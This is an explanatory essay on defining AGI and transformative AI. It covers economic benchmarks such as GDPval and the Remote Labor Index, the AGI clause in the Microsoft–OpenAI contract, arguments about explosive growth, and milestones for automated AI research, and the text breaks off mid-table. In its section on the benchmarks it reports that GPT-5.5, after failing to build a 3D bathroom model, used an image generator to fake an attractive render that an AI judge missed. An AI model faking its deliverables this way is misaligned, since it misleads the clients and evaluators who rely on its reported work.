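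Morris and colleagues instead object that some of what we call intelligence has no clear price. Emotional intelligence may help someone become a successful chief executive, and creativity may produce a bestselling book, but markets probably don't capture the full value of either. A parent's patience with a toddler may not count as economically valuable work, even though a nanny's does.

### Getting a job or making a profit

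Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had proposed a similar standard in 2005. His "employment test" requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs people are paid to do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, treats this test as harder than Goertzel's, in which a robot must earn a university degree by attending classes.

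"Acceptably" is a lower bar than "outperform", but Nilsson's test is stricter than the charter in two other ways. First, it includes physical work. The sample of jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides includes housekeeping cleaner as well as financial examiner and computer programmer. Second, it counts whole jobs. A receptionist answers the phone and books meetings, but also calms an angry visitor and notices when someone has propped open the fire door. A system that could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every job would do very well if "most" referred to tasks, but might still be unable to do any single job from start to finish. Nilsson also argued that researchers should aim for one general system that could learn any of these jobs, rather than a separate program for each, so he had already seen the problem with the plural "systems".

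In 2023, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. As Fortune (2023) describes it, the AI would have to come up with a product, find a manufacturer and sell the result online. Suleyman thought the original Turing test did not measure whether a system could plan over long periods. He calls a system that passes his version "artificial capable intelligence" and regards it as a stage on the way to AGI. By January 2026, when he was running Microsoft's AI division, he had added that the AI must make the money "legally", according to Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026).

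Hackaday (2023), a website for electronics hobbyists, objected that most people would fail this test too. Passing could still be sufficient to show capability, but failing is almost no evidence of lacking it. A system could also pass by luck. If a thousand simple programs each staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return, about a hundred would pass. A tester would need to run the same system many times and look at how it made the money.

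Even then, the result depends on competitors. The first AI able to find an underpriced product and sell it could make a large profit. Once thousands of people have the same AI, competition removes that profit, so a system that passed one year may fail the next with its abilities unchanged. Morris and colleagues add that a goal of pure profit may lead a system to cause harm, but they like the idea of testing an AI on a long, messy project that somebody values.

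### Being able to do a job and having one

Suleyman's test requires an AI to operate in the real economy, whereas Morris and colleagues ask only what a system could do. Their approach counts a system as capable even if law or public distrust keeps it out of a job. It can also detect new abilities sooner. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Economic statistics would therefore reflect a new ability only long after it arrived.

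OpenAI uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what its systems can do and what people do with them. It reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power for reasoning as a typical user. Both have access to much the same technology, so measuring its capability by how people use it would produce very different results for the two.

Wide use can also make a system seem more capable than it is. A chatbot may earn billions because it comes with popular office software or because its maker advertises heavily. Revenue from one very successful product also doesn't show that the system behind it can do anything else.

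The strongest reply in favour of deployment is that it is hard to establish whether a system could do a job. Employers learn things about a new worker in the first month that no interview would have revealed. A test of potential has to imitate the job closely enough to reveal the same problems, which attempts to measure economic ability have struggled to do. Deployment also changes the job. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that projects involving AI had larger budgets and took more hours, which a test of what AI can do alone could not have shown.

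### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks introduced in autumn 2025 test AI on paid work and give very different results. OpenAI built GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Both score AI by the percentage of assignments on which human judges consider its work at least as good as a professional's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
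|---|---|---|
| Assignments | 1,320 tasks that professionals based on their own work | 240 projects, mostly past work by freelancers on Upwork |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides, emails | 3D models, floor plans, animation, audio, web apps |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What the judges decide | Which work is better, or whether they tie | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's |
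| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Best score in July 2026 | No comparable score | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers. Patwardhan and colleagues chose those with the largest total wages within each of the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of American wages, so even a perfect score would not show that a system outperforms people at most work, as measured by wages.

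The people who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the human and AI work without being told which was which, and usually spent over an hour on each comparison. Some of the AI work could still be identified, because OpenAI's models overused dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so any single verdict depends a good deal on the grader's taste.

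A score of 50% on GDPval does not mean that the AI is as good as the professionals. If a share t of the comparisons are ties, and the AI and the professional each win half of the rest, the AI scores

t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2

GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons with experienced professionals and tied 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. It therefore won or tied 74% of the time, whereas a model equal to the professionals, with the same share of ties, would win or tie 57% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro outperformed the professionals on these tasks, although its work was worse about a quarter of the time.

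Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the model first and redoing any bad work. In a simple version of the calculation, a task takes the expert 7 hours, checking the model's attempt takes 1 hour, and the attempt is good enough 74% of the time. The expert then spends an average of 1 + 0.26 × 7 = 2.8 hours per task. This is a large saving, but the system isn't "highly autonomous", since an expert still has to read everything it produces to find the quarter that isn't good enough.

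OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. This gain doesn't show how either model compares with people.

The RLI more closely resembles a real purchase of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples of past work from freelancers, including the original brief, the client's files and the finished product, and recorded what each project had cost. They keep 230 of the 240 projects private. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The evaluators agree about 94% of the time, partly because the early failures were obvious. One system delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes,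 and others changed the appearance of a house from one picture to the next.

Because the RLI's projects have prices, "most" of the work can mean most of the projects or most of their dollar value, and the choice can change how models rank. At launch, Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. But GPT-5's projects were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858, so GPT-5 ranks higher by dollar value. Both sums are less than 1% of the possible $143,991.

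Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with a figure they call autoflation, the fall in the total price of the projects when each goes to the cheapest worker who can do it, human or AI:

1 − Σ min(human cost, AI cost) / Σ human cost

When the AI fails, its cost counts as infinite, so the formula assumes a human does the project at the usual price. If an AI could do a $100 project for $10 but failed at projects worth $200 and $700, autoflation would be 1 − 910/1,000 = 9%, even though the AI had completed a third of the projects. The formula leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempts. In the July tests, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full budget every time, each success would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. The true figure is lower, since most attempts stayed within the budget, but at a success rate of 16%, failed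 attempts still account for much of the spending.

### Why the scores are so far apart

Scores on the two benchmarks differ widely even for the same model. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, although it used a higher reasoning setting for GDPval.

Brand and Burnham suggest two reasons, the length of RLI projects and the general weakness of AI models at work involving images, sound and video. Later evidence counts against length as a reason. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports the July results, grouped the projects by how long they took a person and found that the models' success rate did not fall for longer projects. The models still could not do some jobs that are quick for a person, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding work that would take a person hours.

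The second reason, which explains much more, is that the two benchmarks sample kinds of digital work that barely overlap. RLI evaluators have to be able to view or listen to the product in a web browser, so Mazeika and colleagues left out work that users never see, such as back-end programming, which is some of the work models do best. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit models much better than RLI's tasks do.

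Poor equipment also lowered the RLI's early scores. Brand and Burnham report that models at first had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4% after the testers improved this, so equipment wasn't the main obstacle. By July, models had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised the work before submission. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8 in this setting, though it also had three times the budget. Better models and better harnesses both contributed to the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, and the published results don't separate their effects. The July Scale Labs leaderboard has no results for GPT-6 Astra or its successors.

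The need for human judges makes it hard to keep the RLI up to date. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, which ranked the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. The 3D model it made was a misshapen block, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the AI judge was bad at operating the software for the same reasons GPT-5.5 was.

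Both benchmarks simplify work and exclude physical labour and teamwork. The AI gets a complete brief, works alone and hands in the result, without asking the client questions or learning halfway through that the client wants something else. Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores fell when they gave models less context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even near-perfect scores would mean that workers spend more time delegating and checking, much as programmers now do, not that AI could replace whole occupations. This seems right for GDPval. A very high RLI score would be stronger evidence that AI could replace workers, since a freelancer's whole job on a project is often to take a brief and return a product.

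Epoch AI has tried to include more of the practical difficulties of real work by testing AI on its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research. Models have to find the context and use the tools that an employee would. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An average of 65% could mean that a model completes about two-thirds of its assignments, or that it leaves about a third of every assignment unfinished. An employer could use the first kind of model more easily. Epoch is also one small organisation whose staff are judging their own potential replacements, but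 its tests are closer to Nilsson's idea of a job than either of the larger benchmarks.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

In the one case where a great deal of money depended on whether AGI had arrived, none of these tests decided the question. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

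The charter's definition was too vague for this purpose. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents describing a 2023 agreement between the companies. Under the agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits, about $100 billion in total, that it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

This makes sense as a commercial term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI's technology was good enough to pay it back. But it is a very poor definition of AGI. A company could make $100 billion from a single narrow product, as some have from search advertising or smartphones, and a system that outperformed people at every job might never make that much if rivals had equally good systems and competition drove prices down to cost. The criterion is also less objective than it looks, because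 it refers to the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI could in principle have claimed to meet it before earning the money, and the two companies would have had to argue about a forecast.

In October 2025 the companies changed who would decide. OpenAI would still declare that it had achieved AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The joint announcement, published by OpenAI (2025), set out what depended on the verdict:

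- Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first.

Microsoft would keep its rights to the models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided, so the verdict mattered less than before. It still mattered a lot, because OpenAI would gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict only slightly, since for every $100 in revenue payments Microsoft lost, its shares might rise in value by about $27.

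A panel was a clear improvement on letting OpenAI decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But OpenAI would still choose when to declare AGI and would hold most of the evidence, especially about unreleased models. The announcement didn't define AGI or explain who would choose the experts. Without an agreed test, the panel would have had to decide for itself what "most" and "outperform" meant and how to treat physical work, and one of the world's largest companies would certainly have objected to its answer.

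In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition and the process had not changed, but two months later they dropped both. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause had been dropped, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* came to the same conclusion.

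The Decoder, citing The Information, attributes the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break their contract, so we shouldn't read too much into the timing. Nobody had declared AGI, and the panel never had to reach a verdict, so we don't know how well it would have worked. Still, OpenAI and Microsoft had excellent lawyers and a strong interest in a workable definition, and after trying a profit target and then a panel, they settled on a date and a sum of money, which either side can check without having to define intelligence.

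A government that wants safety rules to apply above some level of capability can't easily use a date instead, because AI might reach that level earlier. It would have to publish the test and the pass mark in advance, and have the testing done by people with no stake in the result. Existing measures of economic ability only partly meet that standard. OpenAI designed GDPval and sells some of the systems it tests. In 2025 OpenAI published results that ranked a competitor's model first and released 220 of the tasks, which is good evidence that it acted fairly. But GDPval v2 is internal, so outsiders can't verify the scores.

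## Transformative AI, defined by its effects on society

"Transformative AI" is defined by how much it changes society, whereas the earlier definitions describe a system's mental abilities, how quickly it learns, or the work it could do. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines the term as AI that sets off a transition roughly as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more so.

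Holden Karnofsky was giving the background to a plan by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to prioritise the risks of advanced AI. For that purpose, he was concerned with how many people AI might affect and how deeply, not with whether a machine was conscious or thought like a person. He therefore started from the largest changes in history.

He knew that this comparison left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI would be transformative if it met any of three conditions:

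- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It was itself the main driver of the transition, for example as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon.

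The second condition resembles the definition in OpenAI's charter but, unlike the charter, it counts jobs as they existed on a fixed date and includes cost. It also describes what AI could do, not what it has done. Karnofsky thought AI that met one of the three conditions would quite likely match the historical comparison too, but he didn't claim that it had to.

Many readers underestimated how large a change he meant. Open Philanthropy later blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The first industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the world wars or the later "industrial revolutions" did.

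Karnofsky's definition sets no time limit on the change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) describes it as requiring a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions took, but his wording would also cover a change that took 150 years.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, needed a definition precise enough to use in a forecast. She estimated that world output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration, from today's 2–3%, would mean growth of 20–30% a year. She therefore counted software as transformative if it would cause growth that fast when used everywhere it was profitable. Software can thus qualify before the economy has changed, but only if someone can work out what full use of it would do. The definition doesn't depend on her forecast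 date, centred on the 2050s, which no longer seems plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

### Grades of transformation

AI could change society a great deal but still less than the industrial revolution did, so *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposes three grades of transformative AI.

| Grade | Change that the AI could cause | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
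|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area of society | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important areas of life | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Widely used language models |
| Radically transformative | Change that is also extreme enough to shift measures of human progress sharply | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

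Only the top grade matches Karnofsky's definition. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity is an example, because getting rid of it would probably kill enormous numbers of people.

The grades are useful because, when two people agree that AI will be "transformative", one may be thinking of electricity and the other of the industrial revolution. But irreversibility alone is a weak test, since Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of technologies that society can hardly abandon include the QWERTY keyboard, which did not transform society as nuclear weapons did.

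The grades are also hard to assign in advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put surveillance in the lowest grade but concede that it could have much wider effects if it led to lasting authoritarian rule. They define every grade by a technology's *potential*, since nobody can be sure what it will do. This makes a claim that a system is transformative very hard to refute, because its defenders can always say the effects are still to come.

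### Growth of 30% a year

A growth rate is easier to check. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. If output grows at a constant annual rate g, it doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. For g = 0.03 this is 0.693/0.0296, or about 23 years, and for g = 0.3 it is 0.693/0.262, or about 2.6 years.

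| Annual growth | Output doubles in | Output after 25 years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 times |

China's economy grew by about 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by catching up with richer countries. In the most advanced economies, trend growth in output per person has never exceeded 3% a year, as The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out. Average output per person worldwide is now about $10,000 a year. At 30% annual growth, it would reach $1 million in about 18 years.

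The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, found such rapid growth very hard to imagine. Americans' incomes are now about 100 times what they need to avoid starvation. Growth of 30% a year per person for 25 years would multiply those incomes by another 700, which is several times the entire improvement from near-starvation to today.

### What the historical comparison rests on

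Davidson's main historical evidence is that growth has sped up before. In the data he uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If the pattern continued, growth would next reach 30%. But output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year for about 150 years.

The early figures are very uncertain, but growth must once have been much slower. Benjamin Jones points out that if American incomes had always grown by 2% a year, they would have been at the starvation threshold about 230 years ago, and too low to survive on before that.

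This doesn't show how much slower growth was, and the tenfold figure depends on that. Cotra's estimate for the period before 1700 is 0.1%, but Davidson's data put growth above 0.3% by about 1400. If 0.3% is closer to the truth, growth sped up only about threefold by Cotra's later date, and a similar acceleration today would bring it to about 10%. If early growth was almost zero, the ratio could be arbitrarily large. Jones therefore prefers to compare differences, noting that growth has risen by about three percentage points and never by anything close to 30.

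Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss growth of 3%, since growth had only ever risen by about 0.3 points. This is a good reply to someone who thinks 30% growth is impossible, but, as Davidson says, it doesn't show that 30% is likely.

Historians and economists also disagree about whether growth accelerated gradually or jumped around the time of the industrial revolution. Davidson cites evidence on both sides. Five regions isolated from one another ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE, which suggests that larger populations steadily produced more ideas. But a model of gradual acceleration doesn't predict how quickly growth rose during the industrial revolution. If growth jumped, there is less of a trend to extend into the future.

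The comparison with the industrial revolution could also use total growth. The economist Brad DeLong's estimates show the world economy more than tripling between 1940 and 1965, a larger proportional increase than during the industrial revolution. By that measure, transformative change has already happened again without annual growth of 30%. The 30% threshold is best treated as a convention that makes forecasts testable.

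### What recent economic models predict

Most economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth are far below this threshold. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists several, which range from about 0.25 to 2 extra percentage points a year. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out that low estimates consider only recent models, whereas high ones assume AGI. The estimates therefore differ partly because they assume different levels of AI capability.

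But economists who take much more capable AI seriously can also predict slower growth. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) argues that "weak links", tasks that improve slowly, hold back the rest of production. Farming illustrates the problem. In 2018 one combine harvester in Illinois gathered 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of American output to a few percent because food became so cheap. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so by similar reasoning an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

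Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports Jones and Tonetti's findings that output might be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% by then. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that once robots can replace human labour, industrial output could double every few years or even months.

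A single threshold fits the 13% scenario poorly. Growth of 13% a year would double output in less than six years, and few people living through it would think it mattered that the rate was below 30%.

### Transformative AI without AGI

Thousands of narrow programs would be transformative if together they raised world economic growth to 30%, even if each could do only its own job, such as designing medicines, driving lorries or running warehouses. None of them would be an AGI by any definition that requires a single system to be general. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) defines transformative AI as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and it explicitly includes narrow systems.

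Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI require fewer programs. AI that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might speed up progress as much as the Scientific Revolution did. It would still have to wait for experimental results, and Benjamin Jones notes that testing a theory in physics might require a bigger particle collider.

Falling costs could also bring large changes without AGI. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten. Even if the best models stopped improving, existing abilities could then become a cheap commodity, a change they compare to mechanical industrialisation. They add that tasks AI still couldn't do might become the bottleneck.

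### AGI without transformation

A system that matched skilled adults at nearly every cognitive task would be a Competent AGI even if it cost $10,000 an hour to run, but no firm would use it at that price to replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour. It would change society very little unless it solved a few problems valuable enough to justify the price. If the cost fell fourfold a year, it would match the worker's wage in just under four years, but the price could stay high if more advanced systems needed much more computing.

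An AGI could instead be cheap but restricted, because the law might forbid its use or its developer might keep it in one laboratory for strategic reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when measurable social change begins. American manufacturing became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but opening an account is much easier than reorganising a factory.

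Neither the expensive AGI nor the restricted one is transformative by Karnofsky's historical comparison. Under Cotra's definition, the expensive system doesn't qualify either, because using it wouldn't be profitable, but the restricted one could, because she assumes that people use software wherever it would be profitable. A system kept in a laboratory could therefore be "transformative AI" without changing the world outside, so a forecast of transformative AI in her sense isn't necessarily a forecast of rapid growth.

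Even a cheap and widely used AGI might not be transformative. Genewein and colleagues accept that its effects could be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

### Knowing when it has happened

If a system must have caused the change to count as transformative AI, nobody can be sure that it qualifies until much of the change has happened. Open Philanthropy suggests that the effects of the industrial revolution may have been nearly inevitable by 1810, though most of them came later. Someone who looked only at output in 1810 would have had little reason to expect those later effects.

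Early signs can help in forecasting transformative AI. *Are we trending toward transformative AI?*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, compares the situation to COVID-19 in January 2020, when cases were few but rising fast enough for some people to foresee an emergency. Extrapolating is harder for AI, because epidemiologists had many past epidemics to draw on, while nobody has seen this kind of transition before.

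Safety rules are meant to prevent harm, so they can't wait for AI's effects to appear. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, because dangerous abilities can matter before they are widely used. Labour and education policy can follow measured economic effects more closely, since governments have more time to adjust it.

### What output leaves out

Nuclear weapons transformed relations between the great powers without causing explosive growth. AI surveillance could likewise help a government suppress dissent for generations while the economy grew at its usual rate. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest of production, may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers forward. Most links have to improve before growth takes off, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking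 one, for example by hacking the financial system.

Changes in daily life may not show up in economic output either. If millions of people spent their evenings talking to a free AI companion instead of their friends, output might barely change.

Growth in output can also overstate the change in most people's lives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise, stagnate or collapse during a transition to AGI, so rapid growth wouldn't guarantee that workers became richer. Korinek also suggested to Davidson that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it traded with did not. Whether this counted as explosive growth would depend on how statisticians valued what the AI systems sold to one another.

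Even if everyone agreed that society had changed, they might disagree about whether AI caused it. Suppose economic growth reaches 30% after AI, cheap fusion power and better robots all arrive in the same decade. AI helped design the reactors, but engineers built them, and we can't observe the same decade without AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that scholars still disagree about how much of the industrial revolution to credit to the steam engine, and that such changes seem to come from clusters of technologies. Economists can estimate each cause's share, but the estimates depend on the economic model they use. Jones and Tonetti, for example, attribute about half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

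### Measures other than growth

Open Philanthropy uses six measures rather than economic output alone, but it doesn't say how to combine them. If health improved enormously while people lost most of their political freedom, an average of the six might show little change even though society had become hardly recognisable.

The share of work that AI takes over is easier to interpret, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect. If AI replaced half of today's work as gradually as machines replaced farm labour, it would meet the standard in *Forecasting Transformative AI* without causing a sudden transition.

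*Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* proposes defining transformative AI as AI that causes significant, irreversible change affecting all of society. This would include AI that led to a permanent surveillance state, even if economic output stayed flat. But it may also include AI with no more impact than smartphones, which is a much lower bar than the industrial revolution. Another approach is to ask experts to compare AI with earlier inventions. In a survey described by Sarma and colleagues, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century". Such comparisons are easy to understand, but two experts may give the same answer with very different inventions in mind.

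Other researchers want to replace economic output both as a measure and as a goal. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes tracking health, security, people's control over their own lives, and the distribution of wealth, among other things. O'Neill and colleagues would judge progress by whether everyone's needs are met within the planet's environmental limits. They argue that extra income adds little to well-being once people have enough, and that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment.

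These are good reasons not to aim for 30% growth. But a change can be large without being good, and a definition of transformative AI has to cover disasters as well as successes. Measures of health, security and political freedom could cover both if researchers chose in advance how far each would have to rise or fall to count as a transformation. None of these proposals does that, which helps explain why forecasters still use growth.

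## Automated AI research as the threshold

Growth of 30% a year would appear in the statistics only after AI had changed the economy. Many people who work on AI watch for an earlier sign, AI that can do AI research. They argue that a company with such a system could use it to build better AI much faster than people can, and that the better AI would soon learn to do most other things. If they are right, the date when AI first matches doctors or accountants matters much less than the date when it can do AI research.

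The statistician I. J. Good made an early version of this argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The argument relies only on the machine's ability to design machines, so a system that was superb at designing AI but mediocre at everything else could start the same process.

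AI might also acquire this ability early. AI research is done on computers, much of it is programming, and a computer can often check whether a change made a model faster or more accurate. That suits reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many things and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The harder part is judgment, such as choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this as an example of work that reinforcement learning suits badly, because success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. An AI that could do all of AI research, including the parts that require judgment, might already be close to AGI.

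### The milestones of AI 2027

The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, define four milestones in AI development. For each milestone, they include a guess at how much faster AI software would improve than if people did the research alone with the same computers.

| Milestone | What the system must be able to do | Guessed speed of progress |
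|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do all the coding in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of the company's computing power | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Be vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | 250 times |
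| Artificial superintelligence | Be much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times |

The superhuman coder implements experiments but doesn't have to decide which ones are worth running. The next milestone requires that skill, which AI researchers call research taste. The definition also requires speed and low cost, so a system that wrote perfect code but used half the company's computers would not qualify.

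An AI could be a superhuman AI researcher without being a Competent AGI, since it could be very bad at teaching or drafting contracts. A Competent AGI only has to match the median professional, so it need not be a superhuman AI researcher, but it could still speed up research a great deal if it were cheap enough for a company to run a million copies.

The same group's later AI Futures Model, from December 2025, replaces the superhuman coder with an "automated coder", which could take over from a leading AI project's entire coding staff. It also adds a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligent, a system must exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best scored 140, superintelligence would start at 220. This definition is more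 exact than "much better", but it is meaningful only if a 40-point gap represents the same difference in ability everywhere on the scale. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, one of the organisation's researchers has published a simpler version of the model that forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research.

### How the loop works

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. A company runs many copies of a model that can do research work.
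2. The copies find improvements, such as a training method that needs half as much computing.
3. The company uses the improvements to train a better model, or an equally good one that is cheaper to run.
4. The same computers can now run more researchers, or better ones, and these begin the next round.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the "effective compute" available to AI grows about 10 times a year. In their estimate, computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times each year, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three. Multiplying these gives about 11, which they round down to 10. Automated research can improve algorithms fastest, since a company can install new software in an afternoon but takes years to build a chip factory.

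AI already does some of the work of developing AI. In September, Anthropic had over 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). The company estimated that its model Claude took part in over 90% of its AI research and development and led 26%, while people still led most of the work.

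### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Even if AI did all the research, progress would not necessarily accelerate, because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A simple equation shows how these two effects compete. Let A be the efficiency of the company's AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. If the company adds no hardware, A grows at the rate

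g = cA<sup>λ − β</sup>

Here c sets the initial pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2<sup>λ</sup>. λ is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share the same computers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Each time A doubles, the same research effort produces 2<sup>β</sup> times less growth.

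Everything depends on which exponent is larger. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes a year.

| λ − β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to improve about 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
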